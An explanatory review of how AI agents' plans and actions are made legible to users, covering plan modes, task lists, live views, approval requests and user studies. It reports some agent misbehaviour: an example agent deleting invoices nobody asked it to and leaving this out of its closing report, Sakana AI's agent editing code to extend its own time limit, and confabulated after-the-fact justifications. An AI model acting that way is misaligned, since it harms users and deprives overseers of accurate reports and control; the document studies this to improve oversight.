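# Making AI agent plans and actions legible to their users

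## Agents, their actions and what it takes to follow them

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that pursues a task through many actions, choosing each one based on earlier results. Its mistakes can directly affect the user's files and accounts because it edits files, runs commands, fills in web forms and sends messages, whereas a chatbot only returns text that the user can ignore. To help users keep track, developers have added plan previews, task lists, approval requests, views of what changed, logs and ways to undo changes. All of these exist to help users catch unwanted actions, meaning actions they would have refused had they understood them, while they can still do something about them.

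### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. At each turn, the software around the model passes it the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a request for a single action such as running a command or sending an email. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this cycle in its developer documentation. Its *How Claude Code works* divides the work of its coding agent into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

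Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a like button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it "believes works", leaving further checking to the user. The loop ends when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. A closing message that reports success can therefore be wrong, like any other model output.

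Because the model only requests actions and ordinary software performs them, that software can record, hold or refuse each request. Approval requests and logs depend on this. The loop also makes the agent's actions hard to predict. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), where the action a at step t depends on the agent's internal state h, what it can observe at that moment o, the user's goal g and the constraints c. The observations that will shape step 40 do not exist at step 1, so nobody can list the actions with certainty in advance. The agent also sees only part of its environment. Windows change while it works, and a permission prompt may appear after it has formed its plan.

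What an agent can change depends on its tools. A coding agent edits program files and runs commands. Its actions are text, so they are exact and fairly easy to record, but a single command can alter thousands of files. A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing, so it can reach nearly anything its user can, including accounts where the user is already logged in. A reader can't interpret a recorded click from its coordinates without knowing what was under the pointer, and Chen and colleagues point out that a click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Clicks also fail in ways that commands do not, because a small coordinate error can hit the wrong button and the screen may change after the agent reads it. Many current agents combine both kinds of action.

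In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks an agent to tidy a shared folder of 240 invoices, correct the totals in a spreadsheet and email a supplier about an overcharge. The agent renames and sorts 229 files, corrects three totals and sends the email. It also deletes the other eleven files, mistaking them for duplicates. They are a landlord's monthly rent invoices for February to December, which differ from January's only in date and number. The agent's closing message accurately reports a tidy folder, correct totals and a sent email, but it doesn't mention the deletions. The bookkeeper never asked for any, though "tidy" arguably covers removing real duplicates. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mistake, in which an agent managing server storage deletes files nobody has opened in a while, including project documents the user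 had meant to review first.

### What "legible" means

The term "legibility" comes from robotics, where Dragan and colleagues introduced it for expressive movement. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes it as a measure of how well a person can tell a robot's goal from a snippet of its motion. If a robot arm swings wide to the left early on, an onlooker can tell which of two cups it is heading for, whereas the shortest path may leave them guessing until the end. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies the idea to plans, where legibility means reducing ambiguity about which of several possible goals an agent is pursuing. The method needs a model of the observer, who infers the goal from the actions. Roughly, a course of action is legible when the observer's probability for the true goal, P(goal | actions so far), rises early. Because legibility depends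 on the observer, the same actions can be legible to an accountant but not to a new intern.

A person who delegates work to a software agent knows the goal but needs to find out whether the agent is pursuing it. The agent's work is legible when it is presented so that the user can tell, in time to act, whether the agent is doing what they want. Timing matters because even a clear record, such as a receipt, doesn't help a user who sees it too late. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices only when it is too late for a refund.

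People who build agents use terms related to legibility loosely. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of early adopters, "transparency" refers to visual displays of agent behaviour, ways of checking outputs, and records to consult afterwards. It helps to distinguish four properties.

A system is transparent when it exposes everything. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) cite Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents that researchers asked about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. The log exposed everything, but a user would have had to read a text as long as a research paper to find a mistake or guess at the reasons for it. Because the log was of a finished run, the user also couldn't have used it to redirect the agents.

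A system is explainable when it gives reasons. Suppose the bookkeeper asks why a file is gone, and the agent replies with a fluent paragraph on why removing duplicates is useful. The reply lists no files and comes after the deletion. It may not even give the real reason, since Shavit and colleagues warn that justifications an agent gives after acting are likely to be confabulated.

A system is steerable when the user can change its course. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, sets out a demanding version called interruptibility, in which people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls. But as Passi and Singh argue, a pause button is no use to somebody who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

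Legibility can exist without the other three. The line "Next: delete 11 rent invoices, February to December" shows almost nothing of the run, gives no reason and comes with no button. The bookkeeper would still know at once that something was wrong, and could close the laptop. The Singapore document also distinguishes a legible run, which people can understand, from an auditable one, which somebody can reconstruct.

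Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where one task for agents was to label moments in a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checked the labels with a plot of two lines, one for the left front leg and one for the right. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, an earlier step has gone wrong. The plot is quick to read, but it doesn't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Any claim that a display makes an agent's errors legible therefore has to name which errors it reveals.

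### Four moments at which a user can act

A user can step in before the agent starts work, while it is working, when it pauses for approval, and after it finishes. The pause counts as a separate stage because the agent stops working during it. Bansal and colleagues arrange users' questions in a similar order: what the agent is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it reached the goal.

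| Moment | Techniques | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Plan preview: a list of intended steps, often editable | "Remove duplicates" may appear as a step, if the agent planned it at the outset |
| During the work | Task list: steps with their status, which changes as the agent proceeds. Live view: the agent's screen or commands as they happen | The deletions may take a second or two |
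| At a pause for approval | Approval request: the agent may not act until the user answers yes or no | The software can hold the deletion, the email or both |
| Afterwards | Diff: a display of what differs between two versions of a file, document or dataset. Action log: a record of tool calls and results, which the software around the agent writes. Restore point: a saved state to which the user can return. Compensating action: a new action that offsets one nobody can undo | The log lists eleven deletions, a restore point may bring the files back, and a mistaken email needs a second email |

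Some techniques belong in more than one row. A diff can appear at an approval pause, before the edit takes effect. A restore point helps afterwards only if the software made it before the damage. Magentic-UI, a research interface for a computer-use agent, has a feature for each moment: users can edit the plan, take over the live browser, approve irreversible actions and review a summary of the finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors with Magentic-UI. They use the word "trace" for everything such an interface shows about a run, including planned steps, descriptions of actions and screenshots.

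Before the work starts, the user can change the plan without having to undo anything, but knows least about what will happen. Afterwards, the user can see what happened, but some of it can't be undone. Shavit and colleagues therefore propose the sensible rule that actions a user can review only after the fact should be easier to reverse than actions that require approval. Under that rule, the agent should pause for approval before sending the supplier email, while the user can review the renamed files afterwards. Whether the deletions need approval depends on whether the shared folder keeps deleted files.

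People who review an agent's work afterwards are also tempted to look only at the result. In another task at the fly laboratory, an agent had to average the speed of every fly in a group. It used the speed of one fly instead, and by luck the figure fell within the permitted tolerance. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had produced the figure.

### Supervising machines before agents

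Monitoring a competent machine is an old problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves human operators with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the rest. Citing experiments by Mackworth, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, because if a plant uses a computer for its ability to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

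In what amounts to an early statement of legibility, Bainbridge wrote that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Agents make this condition hard to meet because they may take hundreds of actions, some in fractions of a second. They also have more latitude than a computer that controls an industrial plant. Users delegate discretion as well as action, as Passi and Singh put it, so the person watching often has no fixed procedure to compare the work against.

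*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed the problem three decades on and found that the ironies remained, although machines had become faster and more reliable. Reliability may even make supervision harder, because operators stop watching closely once a system has worked acceptably for a long time. Passi and Singh expect the same complacency with agents that are right most of the time.

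OpenAI's 2023 paper applied this concern to agents built on language models, listing "legibility of agent activity" among seven safety practices. Shavit and colleagues argued that the more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily they can notice that something has gone wrong and intervene. For this to work, the unwanted action has to appear in the display, and the user has to look at it, recognise it as unwanted, and have the time and means to stop or reverse it. If each of these four steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, users would avert only about two thirds of unwanted actions (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Bainbridge's points about attention concern the second step, whether the user looks, which a better log does little to improve.

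### Measuring whether people notice

To test a display, researchers can give people a set of agent runs, some of them faulty, and record their verdicts. The detection rate is the share of unwanted actions or faulty results that people identify as such. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions or results that they reject. Neither rate means much alone, since somebody who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Overall accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is misleading when faults are rare. If 11 of 240 file operations are faulty, a bookkeeper who approves them all is right about 95 percent of them but has a detection rate of zero.

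Delegating a task to an agent is worth the trouble only if reviewing its work doesn't take too long. Users also need to notice faults early enough to stop them. A study in which people judge finished runs measures only the review time.

Users' confidence ratings are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for measuring whether users detect errors. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the standard Magentic-UI trace with a redesign that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants judged finished runs, half of which were wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 with the standard trace and 4.82 with the redesign, though the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. Overall accuracy was slightly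 higher with the redesign because participants wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. With both displays, participants who missed an error were on average slightly more confident than those who caught one.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was only twelve people and the margins of error are wide. The researchers suspect that the redesign's green check marks contributed to the effect, because the marks appeared wherever the agent's trace listed a requirement as met, even when it had not been met.

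## Plans shown before the work starts

A plan preview gives the user a first chance to refuse an unwanted action, before the agent has changed anything.

### How a plan preview works

Products usually call this feature plan mode. The software first lets the agent read but withholds every tool that could change something. The agent looks through the relevant files, may ask the user a few questions, and drafts a list of steps. The user can edit the list, ask for a different one, or drop the task. When the user approves the plan, the software gives the agent the remaining tools and the agent starts work.

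Coding agents made plan modes popular. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan modes of Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline as of June 2026, citing the makers' documentation. All four restricted the agent to reading while it planned, let the user decide when to switch modes, asked clarifying questions first and updated the status of each step during the work. Claude Code and Cursor asked their questions as multiple-choice cards, and the other two asked in ordinary chat. Only Cursor and VS Code kept the plan on screen throughout. None of the four let users edit individual steps directly in the plan display or run only the first few steps. Add-ons can fill part of this gap. For example, *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review screen where users of terminal-based agents can edit a plan before it runs.

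Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft also built a plan mode for Excel that offered both of the missing features. In early trials they gave one agent the instructions for both planning and doing the work, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They then split the job between a planning agent that has no editing tools and an acting agent that can read the plan but not rewrite it. A read-only phase is more reliable when the agent has no tools for making changes than when it is only told not to make them.

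### Co-planning in Magentic-UI and Cocoa

Researchers call it "co-planning" when the user and the agent work out the plan together. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent first asks about anything unclear in the request. It then writes a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the sub-agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite steps, request changes in chat or have the whole plan regenerated. Work begins only when the user accepts the plan.

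*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons for an agent to plan with its user before starting work. Planning together can expose an ambiguous request, bring in what the user knows, make use of a user who plans better than the agent, and let the user monitor the work less closely afterwards. In the paper's hypothetical example of the second reason, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it. Monitoring less closely is risky because the user is then relying on having caught the problems when approving the plan.

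Cocoa, a system for scientific researchers, puts the plan inside the document where the researcher is already working. The agent offers several plans, and the researcher picks one and edits it like any bulleted list. The researcher can also take over individual steps, and the agent stops when it reaches them. The plan can run all at once or one step at a time. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them.

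Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) compared their system, *Cocoa*, with a chat interface built on the same agent. Sixteen researchers used both on tasks from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat, but ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and took over or handed back 15. Because Cocoa also let them correct results between steps, the higher steering rating can't be attributed to the preview alone. Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, some because time was short. In the longer trial, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that involved making strategic decisions, reading closely or developing an argument.

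In a twelve-person study of Magentic-UI, seven participants edited plans before the work began, usually to add personal preferences. One participant admitted to being lenient with plans because they didn't know exactly how the system worked. Both studies show that people like to shape plans, but neither included deliberately faulty steps, so neither measured how often people catch mistakes.

### What an approved plan commits the agent to

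The same list of steps can be a forecast, a proposal or a binding limit. A forecast describes what the agent expects to do, but the agent may do something else if circumstances change. With a proposal, the agent can't begin work until the user agrees. The software enforces a binding limit by refusing any action outside it.

Most plan modes present a proposal that, once approved, only predicts what the agent will do. In the Excel prototype, for instance, the acting agent receives the approved plan as text to follow, but it also has tools for editing the whole workbook. To enforce a limit, software needs a rule it can check mechanically. In Magentic-UI, users can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before visiting any others. A bookkeeper could similarly let an agent rename and move files but not delete them. Software can't enforce an approved step like "remove duplicates"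 in this way, because the step leaves the agent to decide what counts as a duplicate.

### The argument for previews

The case for plan previews as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. The plan names the steps that matter.
2. The user can judge whether those steps are right.
3. The agent keeps to the plan.
4. If the agent departs from the plan, the user finds out in time.

If either of the first two fails, a bad plan can get through. If the third fails, approval of a good plan means less, and only the fourth still protects the user.

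### What plans leave out

Before starting on the shared folder, the bookkeeper's agent might show this plan:

1. Read the 240 invoices and group them by supplier.
2. Rename the files and sort them into folders.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Correct the totals in the spreadsheet.
5. Email the supplier about the overcharge.

A bookkeeper reading this plan might notice that the agent has picked the wrong folder, or want to read the email before it goes out. A bookkeeper who has to keep every invoice would strike out step 3. One who is happy to lose real duplicates would probably approve it, because the agent's mistake is believing that eleven rent invoices are copies of a twelfth, and the plan doesn't mention rent invoices.

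The agent may not have formed that belief when it writes the plan. If it first compares the files at step 3, the plan can't name them. But the agent can read files during a read-only phase, so it could have compared the invoices while planning and written "Delete 11 rent invoices, February to December". Whether the fault appears in the plan therefore depends partly on how much the agent investigates before drafting it.

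How much a plan tells the user also depends on how much detail the designers allow. Kumar and colleagues told their planning agent to write at most seven one-sentence steps and to leave out low-level implementation details. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median Magentic-UI plan had two steps. But five of the twelve people in the Magentic-UI study complained that plans were wordy or that single steps contained several ideas. A sensible compromise is to keep most steps brief but name the files a step will delete, the recipients of anything it sends and the sums it pays.

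### Whether people can judge a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most detailed test of the second premise. The study recruited 248 people online to complete six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, in a simulation with no real money. It varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they supervised its execution, which produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Those involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each action before the agent took it, and could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different action. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome.

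Three tasks, which people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, began with faulty plans:

- **Currency exchange.** The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so the second transaction never happened.
- **Credit card payment.** The user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number.
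- **TV repair.** The plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of the agent's tools. In the sample run that the researchers published, the agent responded by submitting the repair request a second time.

The other three tasks (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan) began with correct plans. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. The table shows two scores for edited plans, one for the group that only edited and one for the group that also supervised execution.

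| Task | Plan as drafted | Plan after editing | Correct outcome: no involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
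| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing improved the plan in only one task, the currency exchange, and about nine in ten runs of that task still failed. Overall, editing made plans slightly worse. The group that both edited plans and supervised execution had the most correct outcomes, but the overall differences between groups were not significant. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. Supervising execution took more effort and lowered confidence in the execution. General trust in the assistant was about the same in all four groups.

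The published figures imply that people who saw the plans but could not edit them were as likely to distrust a correct plan as a faulty one, at about 13 percent in each case. This comparison is a little unfair to them, since the faulty credit card plan led to a correct outcome in most runs. But the currency plan failed every time nobody edited it, and only about 16 percent of these people distrusted it.

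He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. The plans had tidy numbered steps and covered most of what the user had asked for. Checking the currency plan against the request would not have revealed the fault, because both transactions were there and the fault lay in how the software would translate the step into an action. In the credit card task, the reader had to notice a missing step. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Finished runs can mislead people in a similar way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process had been reasonable.

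Some edits made plans worse, partly because a plan that already scores 5 can only stay the same or fall. The researchers did not trace which edits lowered the scores, but the editing tools point to some likely causes. People deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some found the plans too detailed, and a person who trims a wordy step may remove a date or an account number that the agent needs. Splitting a step that called for one action could produce two actions. The editor also lacked an undo button, which participants asked for. The averages may understate the harm, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

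Some of these results may not carry over to current products. GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than today's models, and the rule of one action per step is unusual. All the riskier tasks had faulty plans and all the safer ones had correct plans, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes make people read more carefully. Better models should write fewer faulty plans, but there is little reason to think the remaining faults will be easier to spot.

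People judge a plan more accurately when everything they need to check it is on the page. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of GPT-4o's plans were right, and people judged 76 percent of them correctly. They could check a plan by following each ball from room to room, whereas a user who reads the step "remove duplicates" can't confirm from it that two invoices are the same.

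Accuracy rose to 88 percent when the plans came with explanations, but the researchers had written these explanations, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. The result shows that people use a reliable verdict, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent's own explanation would help. In another condition, people chose a line in the plan and the model rewrote the plan from there. Their accuracy was 69 percent and their trust was somewhat higher than without the rewrite, though neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that people may examine a plan less critically once they have helped revise it, but a sample of 30 is too small to tell whether this is so.

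*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a user study in which richer ways of editing a plan reduced the effort people felt but did not improve the final plan. The paper concludes that the hard part of editing is checking that a change fits with the steps around it.

Clarifying questions may draw out more of what users want than showing them a plan does. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people use their Excel agent with and without plan mode. Only ten changed the first plan, and only two edited it in the plan display, although 14 spoke well of being able to edit it. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions. With plan mode, 37 percent of their new requirements came from those answers and 7 percent from reading the plan. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without plan mode, but most people preferred plan mode.

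When an agent asks about a specific decision, the user does not have to find that decision in a plan. Asking "Should I delete duplicates or move them to a separate folder?" would probably have protected the rent invoices better than step 3 did, because a cautious bookkeeper could have chosen the folder without foreseeing the agent's mistake.

### Whether agents keep to the plan

A good plan does not guarantee a good result. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-scoring plan still ended in a wrong outcome. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the other failures, it did not produce a valid action.

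The trip to Japan shows how this can happen. In the plan, the agent was to present several itineraries and ask the user to select one. When the agent ran automatically, it chose one itself, often one that contradicted the request. About four in five people who saw the unedited plan trusted it, which was reasonable because the plan was correct. Supervising the agent helped, but more than three quarters of the supervised runs still ended with the wrong result.

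Current agents produce far fewer invalid actions than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Errors of detail are harder to rule out, because an agent can make them while following the plan. An agent departs from an approved plan when it does something the plan does not cover, such as adding a step or changing a recipient. Deleting the rent invoices is a borderline case. The bookkeeper agreed to remove duplicates, and these invoices were not duplicates, so the bookkeeper would say the agent departed from the plan. But the agent took them for duplicates, so it would find nothing wrong when checking its actions against the plan.

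An agent may also fail to adopt users' edits to its plan. In the Magentic-UI study, four participants said the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes.

### Showing departures and revised plans

Some departures from the plan are useful, because an agent that could not adapt would fail when a product was out of stock or a website had moved. During the Cocoa lab study, the system replaced the later steps of a plan 14 times. Users therefore need a way to tell when a plan has changed and whether the change is acceptable.

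Magentic-UI handles this by having its lead agent repeatedly check, as it works, whether the plan still holds. If the agent decides that a new plan is needed, it returns to the planning stage, and the user has to approve the new plan before work continues. This covers only the departures that the agent recognises. Deleting the rent invoices would not trigger a new plan, because the agent would judge that step 3 was going well.

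Three participants wanted changes to the plan to be more visible, but three found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had asked for the change themselves. A brief notice might be enough for changes the user requested, with approval required only for changes the agent initiates.

*Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design, a computer-use agent built around visible plan revisions. When the agent or the user proposes a change, Plover shows the new plan next to the current one, with a short summary of the steps that differ. The current plan stays in force until the user approves the new one. A branching history records each approved version and what prompted it.

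Plover also prevents revisions from changing the record of completed steps. It represents the plan at time t as a pair, Pₜ = (Cₜ, Uₜ), where C holds the completed steps and U the remaining ones. A revision may change U but must keep Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ. The user then has to review only the remaining steps, and the agent can't rewrite the plan to make past actions look intended.

The system can propose a revision itself when the agent seems stuck. It does so only when the agent repeats actions and the screen barely changes, since either sign alone may be an ordinary retry or a slow page. This test detects an agent that is making no progress, but it would miss one that quickly deletes eleven files.

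To see whether failures could be repaired, Venkatesan and colleagues ran 38 difficult benchmark tasks without help, and 26 did not fully succeed. They reran those 26 with a person intervening about twice per task. Seventeen succeeded completely and another six in part. The person was the paper's first author, who knew the system well, and some tasks might have gone better on a second attempt even without intervention. The researchers present the result as an upper bound on what such repairs can achieve. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would notice that a revised plan had gone wrong. In an earlier study, six participants struggled to understand proposed plans and their revisions.

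Comparing two versions of a plan is also limited because it can show only changes in wording. Step 3 of the bookkeeper's plan would read "Remove duplicates" both before and after the agent deleted the rent invoices. To catch that mistake, the bookkeeper would have to see which files the agent was about to delete.

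## Task lists, live views and stepping in during the work

Once an agent starts on its plan, the user can follow it through a task list or a live view of its commands or browser. Both are meant to help the user catch mistakes early, when they are easier to fix. Passi and Singh point out that a small early failure, such as misreading a file, can compound until it is hard or impossible to reverse. A live display can prevent this only if somebody is watching and can successfully step in.

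### How a task list is kept

Most coding agents write their own task lists. The agent breaks the request into items and makes tool calls to mark each one as in progress or done. The software redraws the list but usually doesn't check the work, so a tick may show only that the agent judged the step finished. In the invoice case, the agent would tick "Remove duplicates" after deleting eleven rent invoices.

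Software can require evidence before it changes an item's status. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who run many coding agents. A separate agent drafts a weighted checklist, and the working agents only report against it, so they don't define "finished" themselves. After completing a task, an agent files a receipt with the result, supporting files, any obstacle and the next step. The dashboard accepts the receipt only if its items are on the checklist and its files are in the project and match their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If a file changes later, the dashboard flags the project.

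Overall progress is the sum Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ is an item's share of the project and fᵢ is the fraction of that item that is done. In the researchers' example, a set of 30 test runs makes up 30 percent of a project. When an agent reports 23 finished runs instead of 17, the total rises from 58.4 to 64.4 percent. Work without a receipt keeps its earlier estimate, which appears in a lighter shade.

A matching hash shows that a file is the one the agent reported, but its contents may still be wrong. The total also depends on what is on the checklist. In one of the researchers' own projects, all 30 component checks had passed, but overall progress was only 25 percent because integration was unfinished and a storage problem was blocking quality tests. A checklist covering only the components would have shown the project as complete. About 30 people in the researchers' laboratory use the dashboard,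 but Ye and colleagues have not yet compared it with an ordinary project table.

A simpler safeguard is to keep the agent's report that a task is finished separate from the user's acceptance of the result. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard in which a task's card turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer then inspects the result and confirms it.

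### Progress, activity and direction

Progress is how far the work has got, activity is what the agent is doing now, and direction is whether the work still serves the user's goal. A display can show one of these without the others. The bookkeeper can see progress from three ticks out of five and activity from file names scrolling past, but neither makes it obvious that the agent is deleting records the bookkeeper needs. A running count of invoices per supplier would make that obvious, because the landlord's count would drop from twelve to one.

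Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of an agent meant to carry out scientific research from start to finish. When experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. On a live view, this would have looked like a routine code edit, and a task list might have shown the experiment moving towards completion even though the agent was taking the wrong approach.

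An agent's activity is easy to display but hard to follow, because agents can write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an average adult reads about five per second. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per user instruction, which would take about ten minutes to read.

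Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to display whatever the system can easily supply, such as a scrolling log, but users need a few cues that reveal a failure in time to act. One such cue, from the biology laboratory they observed, is the plot of a fly's leg movements, which shows direction but not progress. The lead researcher also used a line marking the speed above which a leg counts as moving, and shading for the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels are misleading when it is grooming or standing still. Choosing such cues requires knowledge of the task, so they are hard to build into a general-purpose product.

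Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest placing an overview of outcomes beside the list of actions and updating it throughout the run. Software might also help find choices to include in the overview. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces *AgentMonBench*, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can identify consequential choices that an agent did not point out to the user. These include departing from instructions and making assumptions where the request was incomplete.

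### What happens when a user steps in

When a user sends a correction during a run, the software adds it to the record of the session, and the model doesn't read it until its next turn. If a product lets users edit the task list, the new list usually reaches the model as text too. The model may not follow it, as some users of Magentic-UI found when they edited plans.

Pausing makes the software that runs the agent stop calling the model and carrying out its tool calls, so the agent can't ignore the pause. But a command already under way may still finish, and pausing doesn't undo completed actions, such as sending an email. When a user takes over the browser, the agent stops clicking and the user works on the same page. The agent needs to read the screen again before resuming, because the user may have changed it.

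*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, two of whom described redirecting an agent during a run as inefficient and unreliable. One said that a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A likely reason is that the mistaken work stays in the record that the model reads at every turn. Restarting clears that record, but it doesn't restore files the agent has already changed.

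This weakens the case for live displays, since a user who spots a problem may only be able to abandon the run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites similar evidence from a comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

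*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether supervision helps when a website is designed to mislead. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one deceptive design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data or an extra item slipped into the shopping basket. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. They didn't tell the participants that the study was about deceptive designs.

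Participants supervised recordings of tasks, which showed Operator's written plan in one panel and its browser in another. They could pause a recording, let it play to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement, but they couldn't take over the browser.

Tang and colleagues report that participants were less likely to fall for the deceptive design in 14 of 16 tasks when they were supervising, but in the published figures this is true of ten. In four others, everyone avoided the design with or without supervision, and in the remaining two, participants avoided it less often when supervising.

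These figures compare supervisors with people working alone, so they don't show how much a supervisor adds to what the agent would do by itself. An earlier phase of the study gives some indication. When Operator worked unsupervised, it avoided eleven of the designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Splitting the tasks this way gives the following average rates of avoidance:

| Tasks | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
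|---|---|---|
| Eleven where Operator avoided the design | 90% | 98% |
| Five where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

If the recordings went the same way as the earlier runs, participants could do well in the eleven tasks just by letting Operator continue. In the other five, they had to make the decision themselves, and they fell for the design nearly half the time. They still did better than people working alone, perhaps because being asked to confirm made them look more closely. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so differences on individual tasks are uncertain.

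Participants also avoided some deceptive designs without noticing them. They often stopped a task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is cautious, but it can also interrupt sound work. When asked whether they had noticed anything deceptive, participants answered "no" 66 percent of the time after supervised tasks and 59 percent of the time after tasks they did alone.

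The interviews suggest why participants noticed less. Several had looked only at the product Operator selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the two panels and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which took their attention away from the website.

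Participants also felt they had less control. They were happy to delegate form-filling and searching, but they wanted to make financial decisions themselves and to choose when several options were acceptable. They were frustrated when Operator chose without asking.

### How developers supervise agents in practice

Tang and colleagues paid people to watch an agent for short periods, but in everyday work many users hardly watch at all. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did little monitoring during a run and focused on the work before and after it.

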